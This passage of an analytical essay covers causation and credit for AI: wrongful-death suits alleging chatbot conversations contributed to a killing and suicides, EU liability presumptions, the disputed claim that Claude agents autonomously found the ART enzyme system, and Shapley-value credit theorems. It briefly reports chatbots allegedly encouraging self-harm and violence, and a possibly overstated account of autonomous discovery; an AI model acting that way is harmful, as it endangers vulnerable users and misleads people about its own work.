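The two suits rely on many of the same conversations, but they need different counterfactuals. The mother's estate must show that Soelberg would not have killed her if ChatGPT had responded differently. His own estate must show that he would not have killed himself, which he might have done without harming anyone else. In the mother's suit, Soelberg is a third person whose act came between the chatbot and the victim. In his estate's suit, he is the person who died, so his fault could reduce what the estate receives. Two courts could therefore reach different conclusions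 about the same messages without contradicting each other.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether a chatbot's words caused a death. An early 2026 article on Mondaq reported that the court in *Raine* had not resolved duty, defect or causation. The first American wrongful death suit against an AI company concerned a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI. The judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, but the parties settled in January 2026, before trial. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the negligence and wrongful death claims in such cases are likely to be decided on causation and to depend heavily on the facts.

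The closest verdicts are against social media companies. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) reports that courts in New Mexico and California returned verdicts in March holding such companies liable for harm to minors. These verdicts show that juries are willing to hold software companies responsible for harm to young users, but the causal evidence will be different for a chatbot because it writes its own messages to one person.

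### When European courts will presume the causal link

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software as a product, even when people use it over the internet. It covers products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed to "after 8 December". Older products stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them, as Product Law Perspective (2026) explains. A major update could bring an existing chatbot under the directive.

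The claimant must still prove a defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but Article 10 allows a court to presume the link in two situations. One is when the claimant has established the defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it. If a court found a chatbot defective because it encouraged self-harm, a user's self-harm might meet this condition.

The other applies when proof is too difficult. The court must presume the defect, the causal link or both if, even after the company has disclosed its evidence:

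- the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving them, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity; and
- the claimant shows that the defect, the causal link or both are likely.

The directive requires both of these conditions, although a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) joins them with "or". As an example of excessive difficulty, the directive's preamble gives a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that the difficulty is excessive but doesn't have to prove it. The company can contest that argument and can also rebut the presumption.

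How much this helps depends on the standard of proof a country's courts already used. Bird & Bird, another law firm, cites a 2021 judgment in which a Barcelona appeal court required claimants to prove the causal link "conclusively", without relying on judgements of probability. Replacing that standard with "likely" would be a major change. It may change little in a court that already requires only that the link be more likely than not, unless "likely" means a probability below 50%.

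California has been reluctant to shift the burden of proof in this way. In a 1997 asbestos case, the California Supreme Court declined to make manufacturers prove that their products had not caused a cancer. But it let claimants prove causation by showing that a product had contributed substantially to the risk, without showing whose fibres produced the tumour. Courts have not decided whether similar reasoning could apply to a chatbot.

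The presumption also fits some AI cases better than others. Technical complexity may be the main obstacle when nobody can tell why the clinic's software recommended a harmful drug. In a case like Adam's, anyone can read the messages, but it is hard to know what he would have done if they had been different. The directive introduces technical complexity with "in particular", so other kinds of difficulty could count, but a court would have to decide whether ordinary uncertainty about a person's choices is an excessive difficulty.

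The directive and California law also treat other contributors differently:

| Other contributor | California | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| An illness that is nobody's fault | Gets no percentage | Not listed as a reason to reduce liability |
| A third person's act | The company pays only its own percentage of non-economic damages | No reduction in what the company owes the claimant |
| The injured person's own fault | Reduces the damages by that percentage | The court may reduce the damages or refuse them |

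Under the European rule, Soelberg's act would not reduce what a liable company owed his mother's estate, but it could reduce or eliminate what the company owed his own estate. The company could still seek a contribution from a third person under national law. For example, if a doctor carelessly accepted harmful advice from defective software, the patient could recover the full loss from the developer, which would then have to pursue the doctor for a contribution.

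It is less certain that harmful advice will always count as a defect in the software. Under the directive's preamble, information such as the content of media files and e-books is not a product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answers are also information, and a claimant could reply that the defect is in the program that produced them. European courts will have to choose between these views before they consider any presumption about cause.

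## A discovery made with AI help: credit that adds up and credit that guides choices

On 23 September 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced that about 950 copies of its model Claude, working as agents, had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system, which Anthropic called ART, combines a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that writes DNA from an RNA template), a partner gene beside it, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a well-known gene-editing tool. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) explained in mid-October that nobody knew what ART does or had shown that it can edit genes.

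Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team had not published its work, but had shared some of it with Claude while using the model to write code and draft manuscripts. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN.

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes an autonomous discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) compares this announcement with the company's more detailed technical report. The agents searched for candidates and wrote them up without human intervention. Scientists then directed a second phase of analysis, for which Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude had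 found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

Mestre worried that Anthropic had used his team's information to train later models. The company replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists have no access to those transcripts, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART. Mestre does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and says he could not prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on much more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

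### Who may have contributed

| Possible contributor | Contribution | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The Claude agents | Narrowed more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases to 20 written-up candidates, and noticed the repeats | How soon biologists would have published the pattern anyway |
| Anthropic's scientists | The prompt, the direction of the later analysis and the laboratory tests; their team also trains Claude in biology | How far the prompt and the training narrowed the search |
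| Earlier researchers | The DNA data and the discovery of the reverse transcriptase itself | How much of the pattern other biologists already knew |
| The Copenhagen team | A description of the pattern, if it reached the model; otherwise nothing | Whether it reached the model, and whether the agents needed it |

The credit depends on whether the agents would have found ART without the Copenhagen team's work, and whether they would have found it without human guidance. Anthropic could partly test the effect of human guidance by running the search again with vaguer prompts and counting how often the agents still report ART. To test the effect of the team's work, it could use a model trained before the team shared anything about the repeats, but an older model might fail only because it is less capable.

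Even if the agents never had the team's material, the team could still deserve credit for being first. Drafts and saved files could help show who was first, but that is a separate question from whether the team contributed to Anthropic's result. If the two groups worked independently, their case resembles the clinic's two-opinions history, in which the doctor had chosen the drug before she read the same recommendation.

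The division of credit also depends on what counts as the discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, mentions a biologist's widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Nobody has yet done that for ART. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said that AI systems do routine work very well if specialists direct them. He pointed out that the report has six authors, and that four are senior molecular biologists.

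### Why unused routes may not count

Researchers can often reach the same result by building on someone else's work or by starting from scratch. In *It Pays to Brag?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) ask whether credit for the result should depend on the routes nobody took.

Credit provably cannot always lead people to the choice with the most value to society if it must add up to the value of the result and overlapping contributions earn nothing extra. If people who contribute nothing must also get nothing, the person who chooses the route to a discovery may earn the most by choosing the one with the least value to society.

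To state this formally, let N be the set of participants, including a creator who chooses the route, and let r be the route taken. The value v(S, x) is what the group S contributes to the result if the creator uses route x. It is never negative, it is 0 for an empty group, and it never falls when someone joins. A credit rule φ gives participant i the credit φᵢ(v, r), which is never negative either. The three conditions are:

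- **Adding up.** Σᵢ φᵢ(v, r) = v(N, r).
- **Overlap.** φ(v ∨ w, r) + φ(v ∧ w, r) ≤ φ(v, r) + φ(w, r). Here v and w are any two sets of values, ∨ takes the larger of the two at every point, and ∧ takes the smaller.
- **Nothing for a non-contributor.** If i adds nothing to any group on any route, then φᵢ(v, r) = 0.

Suppose there are at least two routes, and let v_r be the same as v except that every value for a route other than r is 0. The theorem states that any rule meeting the adding-up and overlap conditions must satisfy

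φ(v, r) = φ(v_r, r)

It also states that no rule meeting all three conditions can guarantee that the creator's highest-earning routes are among the most valuable, even if we consider only cases where the creator can contribute something.

To prove the equation, we split v into v_r and the values for all the other routes. The values for the other routes contribute nothing to the result on route r, so on their own they would give everyone 0 credit. The two parts never overlap, since at every point at least one of them is 0. So by the overlap condition, nobody can get more credit under v than under v_r. The total credit is the same in both cases, so nobody can get less either.

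The additivity axiom of the Shapley value implies the overlap condition, so the theorem also covers the Shapley value. The overlap condition is stronger than it sounds. The proof applies it to two parts that don't overlap, where it requires that no one get more credit when both routes are considered together than the total they get when each is considered separately. Anyone who thinks an unused alternative should change how we divide the credit already has a reason to reject that requirement. The theorem is most useful for showing how much we commit to by accepting the condition.

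### A better result that earns its creator nothing

The example in the proof has two routes. We can put numbers on it by imagining an engineer who can either write software worth 10 herself or use a colleague's library to produce software worth 100. In the second case, all the value comes from the library.

| Route | Value of the result | Engineer's credit under the three conditions | Engineer's credit under an equal split |
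|---|---|---|---|
| Writes it herself | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Uses the library | 100 | 0 | 50 |

Under the three conditions, the engineer gets all the credit for her own version and none for the library version, so she gets more credit by choosing her own, even though it is worth a tenth as much. The result would be the same if the values were 1 and 100, or 1 and a million.

Counting the choice of a good library as a necessary contribution solves the problem only in some cases. The Shapley value then gives the engineer 50 for using the library, which is more than the 10 she would get for working alone. But if the library route also depends on the work of ten colleagues, each of the 11 people gets about 9.1, and the engineer again prefers to work alone.

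Doron-Arad and Mossel's solution is the equal split in the last column, which divides the value of the result equally among everyone who could have contributed on at least one route. It satisfies the adding-up condition and gives nothing to people who could not have contributed on any route, but it breaks the overlap condition. The engineer gets half of the value whichever route she takes, so she chooses the more valuable one. The drawback is that her colleague gets 5 for a library that the engineer didn't use.

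Other rules would also work. One gives each person a share of the value in proportion to 1 plus the total they could achieve alone, summed over all the routes. The engineer's share is then 11/112, or about 10%, instead of half. If we measured value in hundreds, it would be 35%. The exact shares therefore depend on the unit, which is a reason to distrust them.

The same problem could affect science done with AI. A company that wants to show what its agents can do alone would get more credit for having them rediscover a pattern than for asking a team that already knows it. Working with that team might produce a better result sooner, but the company would have to share the credit.

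### Speaking first or letting the doctor think

In the clinic example, when the AI advised first, the doctor could have found the drug herself but didn't need to. Suppose the AI can choose when to give its advice, and all the patients complete their treatment. Without the AI, 80% would recover. If the AI advises first, the doctor follows its advice and 90% recover. If it waits until she has recorded her own choice, the doctor and the AI each catch some of the other's mistakes and 95% recover.

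Three ways of counting give the AI these credits per patient:

| How we count the doctor's ability | AI speaks first | AI waits |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, only the route taken | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Equal split among everyone who could contribute on either route | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Shapley value, with the doctor working alone as the baseline | 0.05 | 0.075 |

If we count only the route taken, the doctor adds nothing when the AI answers first, so the AI and the patient share the 0.90 equally. When the AI waits, it also shares the credit with the doctor. A developer paid by this rule would want the software to answer before the doctor has time to think, even though fewer patients would recover.

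Both of the other methods favour waiting, but they treat the doctor's ability differently. The equal split gives her a third of the credit even if she never uses her judgement, so she has some reason to maintain her skill. It would also give the AI a third if the AI gave no advice. The baseline method credits the AI with half of the improvement over what the doctor would have achieved alone, but gives the doctor no credit.

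The baseline method is compatible with the theorem because its values already include the doctor's ability. The patient's adherence is worth 0.80 without the AI, since the doctor would treat him anyway. The theorem rules out changing the credits because of an unused route when the values for the route taken stay the same. Doron-Arad and Mossel note that it does not rule out using counterfactuals to set those values. Much of the disagreement about unused routes is therefore about what to include in the values.

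### Why no split of the whole output is enough

So far, choosing the better route has required no extra effort from the creator. If using the library required effort that the engineer valued at 60, she would refuse under the equal split. Her credit would rise by only 45, although the result would be worth 90 more.

Bengt Holmström showed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that this problem is general. If everyone in a team can see the total output but not each member's effort, then under fairly standard assumptions, no way of dividing the whole output among the members gives all of them the right incentive. A member whose extra effort adds 1 to the output needs to receive the whole 1 to weigh it properly against the effort, but the same is true of every other member, and they have only that 1 to share.

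A small example shows why no formula can avoid the problem. The clinic and the AI's developer can each carry out a safety check that costs 6 and adds 10 to the value of their joint work, so both checks are worth doing. The total is 20 if both check and 10 if only one does. To prefer checking, each must receive at least 6 more when the total is 20 than when it is 10. Together they would need 12 more, but the total rises by only 10.

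Paying each of them the full difference they make solves this. For example, each could receive the total minus a fixed 10. If both check, each gets 10, which uses up the total of 20. Anyone who skips the check saves 6 but loses 10, so both will check. If one did skip it, each would get 0 and 10 would be left over. Dividing that 10 between them would restore the original problem, so an outsider has to keep it. Holmström saw this as a reason for firms to have owners who are not members of the team. The arrangement has its own risk, because the outsider gains when somebody fails.

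Full marginal contributions can also add up to more than the total. When the clinic's AI waits, it adds 0.15 to the recovery rate and the patient's adherence adds 0.95. Crediting both in full would take 1.10, but there is only 0.95 to divide.

The liability rules that gave two polluting firms the right incentives are consistent with Holmström's result, because a court can often see which firm was careless and charge only that one. Holmström's team members share a total that doesn't show who worked. A clinic would be more like the court's case if it logged what the AI recommended and what the doctor thought beforehand.

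### Shapley values and charitable impact

Charities and their donors face a similar choice between credit that adds up and credit that measures the difference each made. Many people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to help others, judge an action by its counterfactual impact, which is the value of the world with the action minus its value without it. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that the Shapley value is a better measure when several people are involved.

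In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10.

| Choice | Total good | Counterfactual impact of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project | 15 | 15 | 7.5 |
| Separate projects | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Each donor can claim all 15 units from the joint project, because it would have failed if either had pulled out. If both try to maximise the impact they can claim, they choose the joint project and do less good. The Shapley value counts the 15 units only once and favours the separate projects.

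Counterfactual impact can also give too little credit, as the but-for test does in cases of overdetermination. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently at about the same time, so each has a counterfactual impact of 0, but the Shapley value gives each half the credit. Sempere adds that the Shapley value removes a reason to act strategically. Alice might wait until Bob has paid for his half of the joint project and then claim all 15 units, but the order in which they pay doesn't change her Shapley value.

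These are good arguments for using the Shapley value in reports of what people have achieved. If four charities are all necessary to save one life and each reports saving it, a reader who adds up their reports will count four lives.

These are weaker arguments for using the Shapley value to decide what to do, because a choice should rest on the difference it makes. In another of Sempere's examples, 20 people can each do a separate project worth 10 or join a project that is worth 100 but needs all of them. Working separately would be better, since it would produce 200 in total. But suppose 19 of them have already committed to the joint project and can't change their minds. If the last person joins, the total is 100, and if she doesn't, it is 10. Her Shapley value would be 5 for joining and 10 for working alone, so by that measure she should let the joint project fail.

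Counterfactual reasoning gives the right answer here, and it does not require Alice and Bob to choose the joint project. If Alice expects Bob to fund a separate project, her $1,000 achieves nothing in the joint project and 10 units in a separate one. They may still both choose the joint project because each expects the other to. They can solve this coordination problem by talking to each other and comparing the 15 units from the joint project with the 20 from two separate ones.

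Sempere also offers an informal proof that people who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together do the most good. This is not true in general, because the Shapley value can give credit for duplicated work. It gives Newton and Leibniz fair credit for calculus, but it would also encourage a third mathematician to invent calculus again. Suppose a problem is worth 12 to solve, either of two people can solve it alone, and the second person could instead do other work worth 5. The second person adds nothing by working on the same problem, but would get a Shapley value of 6 for it. If both maximise their Shapley value, they both work on the problem and produce 12, when they could have produced 17.

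Another reply is that the Shapley value depends on who is listed as a contributor, a difficulty Sempere acknowledges. In his example, an Indian state vaccinates 30% of its 10 million people, and a charity raises this to 35% by spending $100,000 on reminders. The charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If we list the government as ten necessary agencies instead of one body, the charity's value falls to about 45,000 vaccinations, at $2.20 each. Its counterfactual impact is 500,000 vaccinations, at $0.20 each, however we group the agencies. A donor deciding whether to pay for the reminders needs the $0.20 figure, provided nobody else would have sent them.

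The two purposes also call for different kinds of credit in the dispute over ART. People who decide on authorship or a prize may want shares that add up, and they could reasonably give the Copenhagen team a share for an independent discovery. A company deciding whether to pay for another search needs to know how many patterns its agents would find beyond those that biologists would soon publish anyway. If the Copenhagen team was about to publish, the search in September only made ART public somewhat earlier, even if the agents found it by themselves.
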